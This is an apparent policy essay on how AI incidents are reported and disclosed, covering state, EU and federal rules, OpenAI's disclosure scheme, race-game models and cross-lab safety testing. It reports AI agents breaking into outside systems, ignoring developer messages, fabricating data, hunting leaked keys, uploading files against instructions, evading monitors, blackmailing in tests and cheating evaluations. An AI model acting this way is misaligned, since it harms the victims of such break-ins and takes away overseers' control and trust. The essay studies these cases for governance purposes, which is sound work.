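They wrote in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had read the agents' reasoning. The outside review in August found falsified records but only weak signs that agents had tried to deceive people rather than the automatic scorer. A lawyer could argue that the scorer is one of the developer's controls. This would strengthen the case on deception but would not make the catastrophic risk easier to prove.

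Arnold and Llerena also object that officials often cannot tell whether an incident shows deception or increased risk until they have the facts, which a report is meant to supply. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even when no harm has followed. They would let an agency adjust this list because they expect the important categories to change as people learn more.

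Even a company that has to report an incident doesn't have to say much about it. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An official would not learn from these details how hard it was for the agents to escape, what pressures the task put on them, or whether similar incidents had happened before. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to investigate such questions.

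California also exempts these reports from its public records law, so OpenAI could have reported the breach to the state without the public learning of it. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised annual summary, which may show how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

Failing to report carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its old records. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, the fine adds very little to what a developer loses if it is found out. Other laws don't add much either, because the main federal law against hacking requires proof of intentional access, and Fischer and Presta argue that this requirement is hard to apply when an AI agent acts by itself. But SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, which may encourage reporting more than the fine does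 by making discovery more likely.

### The European duty

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach does not clearly fit this definition either, although Fischer and Presta note that non-binding guidance from the Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches.

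A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, fills in some of the detail. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They can send incomplete information at first and add to it later. This suits accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where for weeks the company did not know how many agents were involved or when the behaviour began.

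OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to Fischer and Presta, who cite Euronews, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. The office had gained enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026, including powers to demand information and to seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines of that size are high enough to matter to a large developer, unlike California's. But the investigation could also discourage reporting, since OpenAI sent a report that the law may not have required and then faced questions about what it left out. The breach was already public, though, so OpenAI would probably have faced questions even if it hadn't reported it.

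### OpenAI's own scheme

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a procedure for publishing cases in which its models act against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case. The company's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure, and 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which generally involve complex cases and third parties, take longer. An employee who thinks a rejected case should be published can appeal to senior leadership.

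OpenAI published six cases the same day:

- An unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into the summaries that it used as its own memory, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
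- A model that could not find the earnings data it needed looked for exposed access keys on GitHub, tried to use disposable email accounts, and finally made up the figures.
- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to exchange requests and answers.
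- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services so that other agents could retrieve it, although their instructions told them to use only local files.

OpenAI had already disclosed some of this in August, when it described agents using an improvised message board. Fried and Sabin date the two uploads to October 2025 and January 2026, so the public learned of the earlier one about 11 months after it happened. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) instead reports that all six cases came from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin's account is more credible because it gives specific months.

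Publishing these cases is reasonable evidence of candour, because most of them happened inside OpenAI's systems, where outsiders were unlikely to find them, and none made the company look good. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common standard for disclosure and that he hoped the scheme would help create one.

But OpenAI still decides which cases qualify, and an employee who disagrees can appeal only to the company's own leaders. The fixed deadlines apply mainly to cases that affect no one outside the company. The Medicare breach involved a foreign government and an unrepaired flaw, so it would almost certainly have gone on the slowest track, for which OpenAI set no deadline. OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before an investigation ends, though security and legal obligations can delay the details. A better scheme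 would set a short deadline for privately notifying the victim and leave the publication date flexible.

Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI did not consider any of this a breach. That may be correct, but it shows how much the number of incidents counted can depend on what a company calls a breach.

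Published counts of incidents vary widely. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, while OpenAI had published six. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI hid the rest, because the larger figure covers both companies and includes cases in which models got round monitors during the companies' own tests. Many of these incidents may be brief or harmless, or results the testers were trying to produce. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security firm Mitiga counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. He thinks the true number is over 80 and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. His firm sells protection against such incidents, and he does not give the criteria for his tally. Without a common definition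 of an incident, nobody can calculate what share of its incidents a company has disclosed.

### A federal demand without a penalty

In October, after the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports and described reporting and repair as a national security duty. It did not explain how officials would check compliance or punish violations, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian article, notes that the force is not a regulator, that no federal law requires such reports, and that bills that would require them have stalled in Congress.

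The demand may even have made reporting less attractive. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish report, adds that the administration expected companies to compensate those harmed and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. These requests are reasonable, but they fall on the company that reports, while a company that stayed silent faced only an unspecified threat if it was caught.

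Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, also told CNBC on 12 October that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that he discussed independent auditors whose findings officials could verify, and pointed to existing liability laws. Independent checks would make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, which would give companies more reason to report them.

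On 15 October the force assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, a Turkish article, reports that the force also adopted its charter that day, which started a 120-day period for a report on AI's risks and opportunities. That period ends on 12 February 2027. Michael's appointment is awkward for at least one company, Anthropic, because his department had designated it a supply-chain risk and the two were fighting in court. Anthropic would have to report its worst accidents through the process he designs.

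A day later three federal agencies published voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST is the standards institute that houses the government's testing centre CAISI, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian networks. ("Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new term for AI. President Trump ordered agencies to adopt it in September, and the testing centre is now called CAISSI.)

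The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. An action counts as instructed if an attacker tricked the model into it. An incident can qualify even if it affects no outsiders. The agencies define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. These definitions differ greatly from those in the state laws.

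| Event | Critical safety incident under state law? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Doubtful | Yes |
| Agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Probably not | Yes |
| Model files real visa applications | No | Probably |
| Mythos 5 deceives a software maintainer in AISI's test | Probably not | Yes |
| Amazon's researchers jailbreak Fable 5 | No | No |

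The federal definition covers nearly all the events that worried officials in 2026, but nobody has to act on it. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says companies should meet their existing legal duties and voluntarily share information on control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA. It also says they should tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work. Until they agree on one, a company that reports every near-miss may look much worse than one that reports only disasters.

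The Mitiga executive's main objection is that the guidance is for organisations that train and test agents, while the victims were doing neither. The agencies did include coordination with affected parties among the ten practices, but he is right that a company in Hugging Face's position would find little advice on what to do when somebody else's agent breaks in.

### Relief for whom?

By November the administration was talking less about punishment and more about encouragement. The force met on 12 November, and press accounts disagree about whom it wanted to protect. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that officials urged agencies to limit liability for security incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report them. Marchive's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles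 jouer en paix* (2026) also interprets the relief as covering AI companies whose models carry out attacks.

Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies that suffer such attacks. The article quotes a statement about organisations that until recently had "reasonable protections in place", which sounds like a description of victims. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, which relies on an administration spokesperson, also reports that the task force discussed protecting critical infrastructure providers who come forward. The relief was probably meant mainly for victims of attacks.

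Relief for AI companies would reduce what they lose by reporting an incident, but if it covered the incident as well as the report, it would also weaken their reasons to prevent the next one. Relief for victims would not reduce what a developer stands to lose. It would encourage victims such as banks or hospitals to report attacks, and some of those reports would lead back to a developer, which makes discovery more likely. This works only if victims notice the attacks, and the two companies that Anthropic contacted first in July had not.

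Little about incident reporting had been settled by December. Michael had reported progress on national standards at the November meeting, but on 30 November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. NIST planned to revise its general guidance on incidents and study how organisations should share evidence, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

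### Do volunteers get the worst of it?

Arnold and Llerena warn that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Congress's questions to OpenAI and the White House's rebuke of Anthropic fit this warning, but the mild official reaction to the breaches Anthropic disclosed in July does not. The environmental evidence shows that regulators can learn to treat companies that volunteer information better. The EPA had written down in advance what a company would gain by reporting and what it had to do in return, but nobody had made AI companies such an offer.

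A common duty to report would reduce the disadvantage, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking the law, not just saying less than its rivals. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose. The coalition wanted binding safety standards and compulsory independent audits, which go well beyond a duty to report. Audits could also help enforce that duty, since a company that expects no checks can ignore it as easily as a voluntary scheme.

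Officials could not consider a company candid just because it obeyed the law, but they could still learn something from how promptly and completely each company reported.

Companies have good reason to want their reports kept confidential. Hoefer points out that a frank report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. A company that expects its report to appear in court will have lawyers remove whatever is most useful for preventing the next accident. To reduce the legal risk of reporting, officials could promise not to use the report itself as evidence, but still punish the conduct it describes if they can prove it in other ways.

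Too much confidentiality also has drawbacks. Arnold and Llerena observe that much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from outsiders arguing in public, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They suggest that companies could anonymise and combine some reports, so that officials could learn from them without punishing whoever had looked hardest for problems. But anonymous reports would not show the public, or officials without access to the originals, which companies keep having the same accident, so neither group could use them to decide whether a particular company's record justifies trust.

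Giving the parties information at different times eases much of this conflict. A victim needs to know within hours which system the agent entered. Officials need a short notice soon afterwards, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that the full report could wait until the company has contained the incident. The public could get a named account once the victim has repaired the flaw, with working attacks and personal data removed.

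### Reporting abilities before anything goes wrong

Incident rules do not cover a dangerous capability that a model shows in a test but that has not yet been misused. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a process for reporting such capabilities. Dual-use capabilities, such as finding software flaws, can serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. Developers and others who find one would send the evidence to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or under a legal duty. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies able to investigate the danger or prepare for it.

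Computer security experts handle ordinary software flaws similarly, telling the maker first and the public after the repair. A model's ability is harder to fix than a flaw because the developer may not be able to remove it and rivals may soon have it too, so the main benefit of early notice is giving defenders time. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders some time in April, but Anthropic chose who received access, and officials later objected to some of its choices. A coordinator could have chosen under rules that both Anthropic and the officials had accepted. Its technical staff could also have received Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 and compared it with what other models could do before anyone issued an order.

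The coordinator would need experts who can judge a report and enough independence that developers would not expect each report to lead to an export order. CAISSI is an obvious candidate but is poorly equipped, with an annual budget of only $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AISI, according to Delo. CAISSI is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5.

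## Disclosure between rivals: companies, and the United States and China

When a developer reports that its model can attack computer networks, competitors learn that such a model is possible and who has it. They may strengthen their own safeguards or speed up their own development. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because its next model, Astra, might pose critical hacking risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that this could put OpenAI on a different release schedule from Anthropic, which had just insisted that it did not need to slow down. A competitor could infer from the announcement that OpenAI had a very capable model and that its release might be delayed.

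Governments have the same worry about each other. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sharing test results with a rival could help both sides avoid an accident, but it could also make them race harder.

### A race in which knowledge adds danger

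*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

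Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculated how much safety teams would choose under three conditions. The results for two teams are as follows.

If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of s = μ/(2e), or full safety if that exceeds 1. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it, so its expected gain is (ε/μ) × e × s. But it already had a 1/2 chance of winning, and in that case the cut lowers its payoff by ε, so its expected loss is ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e).

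If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(1 + e), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk than stronger ones.

If both capabilities are public, only the leader's margin Δ matters, and the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to 1. Suppose e = 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader sets its safety at 0.3, the other team could catch up only by giving up all its precautions, which would make its victory a certain disaster. The other team gains nothing from that, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.3, but no higher. A leader ahead by only 0.1 runs a 90% risk of disaster.

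Their formulas give these risks for two sets of values:

| Risk of disaster with two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), capability matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), capability matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Making private knowledge public raises the danger in the first row and lowers it in the second. When capabilities are private, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, which seldom happens when μ is high, but when capabilities are public, one is likely whenever the two teams have similar capabilities.

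The model can't be used to judge whether a company should publish a particular test result, because no team in it decides what to reveal. It also leaves out agreements between teams. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and so to reach agreements. This drawback could outweigh the effect they calculated, since two teams that agreed to be careful would not be in the race they modeled.

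### When public knowledge is safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They model two states, and a state whose score is ahead by some lead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 99% of the time if m is 10.

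In almost every case they examined, a more decisive race was more dangerous, because giving up a little safety raised the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determined whether public knowledge of capabilities helped. In their main example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) was above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are close have little reason to cut corners if luck will probably decide the winner. Under secrecy, states raise their safety more slowly as luck becomes more important, because much of the danger comes from weak states that gamble without knowing how far behind they are.

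Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races are less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. On this view, publishing capabilities is helpful early in a race but dangerous late in it. This is hard to apply to AI because nobody has measured decisiveness (m), and companies may disagree about how near the end is. Competitors' beliefs also matter, so a company that exaggerates how fast and certain progress is could make its rivals more reckless.

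Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The boast was false, but the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They think a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented this race. They use Sputnik, the first satellite, as an example of public knowledge making things worse. After Sputnik, the United States revived its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite within four months.

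These cases fit the model but hardly test it. Sputnik launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, so it is hard to attribute the missile race to secrecy and the space race to openness. The boast is still a useful warning that unverifiable claims of capability can frighten a rival as much as true ones.

In an extension of the model, the loser can also cause a disaster. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each has less control over whether a disaster happens. This version seems closer to AI in 2026, when models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all broke into real companies' systems even though no one had won the competition.

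### Sharing methods instead of scores

These results concern knowledge of capabilities. Knowing how to make a model safe is different, because it can make precautions cheaper. If a shared method halved what safety costs both teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the effect would be the same as doubling μ. With public capabilities and high enmity, the risk in the first row of the table would fall from 42% to 23%. (They do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas.)

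Rivals have good reason to share a test for deception or a way of monitoring agents, even if they keep their scores to themselves. But they can't always share safety work without revealing something about capabilities. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a set of hacking tasks hard enough to challenge the newest model gives some idea of what that model can do.

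Rivals can also trade knowledge for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement in which the side that is behind does not pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The agreement can enforce itself because each side loses something if it ends. The rivals' hostility matters here too. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A leader facing such a rival might sensibly share ways to reduce the risk but withhold whatever would help the rival catch up.

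### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August, Anthropic in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) and OpenAI in a parallel account (OpenAI, 2025).

Neither company had to reveal much. Each tested models the other already sold, through the same interface that paying customers used. Their main concession was to relax some of the filters outside their models so that the tests would measure the models themselves. Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. The companies also exchanged results before publishing them to avoid misunderstandings.

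| What the tests measured | Finding about the rival's models | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Help with misuse (Anthropic) | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with drug recipes, bombs and planning attacks | Some filters were off, and the instructions encouraged compliance |
| Blackmail (Anthropic) | o3 blackmailed in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models |
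| Factual questions without web access (OpenAI) | Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% | They made few false statements as a result |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (OpenAI) | Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the main test | Most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader |
| Scheming, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each (OpenAI) | Almost no difference between the companies | OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios against its own smaller models |

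These figures don't show which company's model is safer. Anthropic had reported in May that Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer in 84% of runs, but that result came from a different scenario than o3's 9%. Bowman and colleagues say that even within their own set, the figures for o3 and o4-mini are not directly comparable with those for other models. They recommend treating such tests as proof that a model will sometimes misbehave, not as a measure of how often.

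Each company also knew its own models best. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models in software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Claude models looked much more dangerous than OpenAI's on a test of hidden sabotage, but Anthropic attributed most of the difference to similar trouble with tools, which also makes a model worse at sabotage.

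The reports were mild, and in places generous, though each company could have used the exercise to embarrass its rival. Bowman and colleagues wrote in their summary that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as Anthropic's own models overall. Their detailed findings support this for o3, but o4-mini did worse on many measures, including how readily it helped with misuse. OpenAI reported that the Claude models slightly beat o3 on a test of whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to talk it out of them. It also explained that grader errors had made the Claude models look more vulnerable to jailbreaks than they were.

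The companies may have acted in good faith. Each may also have avoided unfair attacks because the other was about to report on it and could do the same. The second explanation is a reason to publish at the same time. But companies that report on each other may also be too gentle, and outsiders had no simple way to check for this.

Both companies pointed out that newer models had already improved. OpenAI wrote several paragraphs about GPT-5, which came out after Anthropic had finished testing, so the exercise did not test OpenAI's claims about that model.

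### A quarrel over commercial access

Anthropic and OpenAI had a separate dispute before they published their safety test results. On 1 August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that the company accused OpenAI's technical staff of using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products or train competing models. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard industry practice.

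The dispute shows how hard it is to tell safety testing from competitive research. An engineer who gives Claude programming tasks may want to know whether it writes dangerous code, or how good GPT-5 has to be to beat it. The requests could look identical to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests, and both reports came out as planned less than four weeks later. The companies evidently cooperated on safety while distrusting each other's commercial intentions.

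The exercise did not immediately become routine. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to be a "small part" of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and requires expertise in unfamiliar models. They thought releasing test materials publicly could be easier to expand.

More than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to a report in The Information summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Neither company would keep the other's data from the tests. Rai notes that nobody had presented the deal as complete. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* also describes access to commercial models only.

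A ban on keeping data would make it harder to train a competing model on the results, though the testers would still remember what they learned. The more serious limit is that the agreement would cover only models already on sale. A rival's warning would be most useful before release, but that is also when the developer risks most by showing a competitor the model.

An outside tester can compare rivals without this problem. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often they cheated to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the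 conclusions, but it has also developed tests jointly with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Such comparisons supplement the companies' own work. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing remained inside the companies in November 2026.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Large American developers also have a standing agreement to share warnings. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, announced in March 2025 that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

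Flaws and threats should be the easiest things for companies to share. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and a warning about an attacker reveals little about how good the sender's model is. Sharing the finding that a model has a dangerous capability is more awkward, for the reasons given in the race models. Confidential sharing keeps the details from attackers and the public, but it still gives them to the competitors a company may be most anxious about.

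The agreement also doesn't specify when officials should be told of a finding. Amazon and Anthropic were both members in June 2026, when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The agreement covers jailbreaks, but the dispute that followed was about what the government should do with the finding.

### Inspections that reveal too little or too much

States that want to limit a dangerous technology usually need a way to check that the other side is complying. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the difficulty of doing this safely is the main obstacle to arms control. An inspection has to reveal enough to show that the inspected state is keeping its promise, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or overtake it. If one state needs to see more than the other can safely show, they will not reach an agreement, even if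 both would prefer one to an arms race.

One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors who could visit any site to look for banned weapons could also learn where the government and its forces were vulnerable. A state in that position has a reason to obstruct inspectors even if it has nothing illegal to hide, so obstruction is not clear evidence of cheating.

AI may narrow the acceptable range of disclosure. If China showed American inspectors only a summary of its test results, they could not tell whether the testers had searched hard or whether the model had done badly on purpose. If China gave the inspectors a full copy of the model, they could run any test they liked, but they could also use the model or study how to attack it. An inspection might also reveal that the two countries are closer in AI capability than either had thought. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model,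 that discovery would make both countries less careful if the race were decisive.

Inspectors could examine some things at lower risk. For example, they could check whether a laboratory isolates its agents from the internet during hacking tests, without seeing how the agents scored. This would address the failure behind several of the accidents of 2026, though it would not establish how dangerous a model is.

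### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

A country can test a rival's models without permission if the rival publishes their weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this, so anyone can download and run its models. In September 2025, *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published by the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

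CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

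The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, but the comparison has weaknesses. An American company that serves a model from its own computers can add filters, whereas a downloaded model comes without them, so the comparison may partly measure the difference between two ways of distributing AI. CAISI also tested gpt-oss, whose weights are public, and comparing against that model alone would be fairer in this respect. GPT-5 was also more than two months newer than R1-0528. Finally, users can't work out how often an attack succeeds from "12 times as likely" alone.

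DeepSeek had published its own safety assessment in *Nature* less than two weeks earlier. It rated the built-in safety of its original R1 model as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated the model safer when it ran with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they used different tests and people who download the weights do not get the risk-control system. CAISI's result is more relevant to those people.

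The report's presentation made people in China less likely to take it as a safety warning. CAISI put security flaws, political narratives, prices and a ranking of national performance in one document. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, cited it as evidence that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. The jailbreak figures may be accurate, but a Chinese developer could reasonably suspect that the department had published them to help American companies sell their models. Sharing the findings privately with DeepSeek before publication, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other, would have been better evidence of concern for safety.

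### What Chinese developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, or 3.6%, in October 2026. Outsiders therefore have very little evidence about the safety of most Chinese models. The other 826 may still have been tested, because developers can keep results private or share them only with officials.

The figure also doesn't show that Chinese developers are more secretive than American ones, since SemiAnalysis gave no matching figure for the United States. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards would be a poor substitute, because those are two of the most closely watched companies, while the 857 releases must include many from much less prominent developers. A fair comparison would use the same definitions of a release and a safety result in both countries.

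The count of 826 doesn't show whether Chinese laboratories are concealing test results or testing very little. An American official who assumes that they all test thoroughly will see 826 possible concealments, while one who assumes that most of them test very little will see carelessness.

### A channel for incidents

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating with China about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue about AI, with the next exchange due by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement a day later referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

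An incident channel requires much less openness than an inspection. Suppose an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, much as OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Chinese officials might well think American intelligence was responsible. A quick message naming the system and explaining how to block the agent could prevent retaliation without disclosing the model's test scores or any details of its design.

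Such a message would still reveal something about the agent's capability, namely what kind of defences it could get through. The sender would also be admitting that one of its companies had lost control of a model, to a government that might use the admission against it. The recipient might doubt that the break-in was an accident, since a government caught spying would have reason to say the same. The claim would be more believable if the sender had a record of promptly reporting incidents that the other side had not yet discovered.

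## Company warnings, and the commitments meant to back them

In September 2026, and again on 30 November, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that AI could escape human control and asked for limits on their own industry. Outsiders can rerun a hacking test, but they can't check a warning about models that only the company has seen or that nobody has built yet. Grossman's argument about silence doesn't apply here, because he assumed that a seller may hide facts but not misstate them. Economists have other models for statements that anyone could make, whether or not they are true.

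### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed party that sends a message to a listener, who then decides what to do. The informed party can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. Suppose a company knows how dangerous AI is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The company wants them stricter by an amount b, perhaps because strict rules would hinder smaller competitors.

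The company can't credibly report the exact number, because it would gain by exaggerating. But if b is 0.1, it can credibly say whether the danger is below or above 0.3. A regulator who hears "below" sets the strictness at 0.15, the middle of that range, and one who hears "above" sets it at 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it doesn't care which message it sends. Below that point it prefers the first message and above it the second, so it has no reason to lie. In general the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the line disappears and the regulator should ignore whatever the company says. (This assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of its distance from the rules it wants.)

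The direction of the bias matters too. If the regulator thinks the company wants rules that are too lax by 0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and a warning raises the regulator's estimate to 0.85 instead of 0.65. An official who thinks that AI companies dislike regulation should therefore take their warnings more seriously than one who thinks they want it.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how an action can persuade people when words can't. Employers can't see which applicants are able, but able people find education easier. Suppose employers pay workers 2 if they have a degree and 1 if they don't. If the effort of earning a degree is equivalent to losing 0.75 in pay for able people and 1.5 for the rest, only able people will earn one, because it raises pay by 1. The degree then identifies able workers even if it teaches them nothing.

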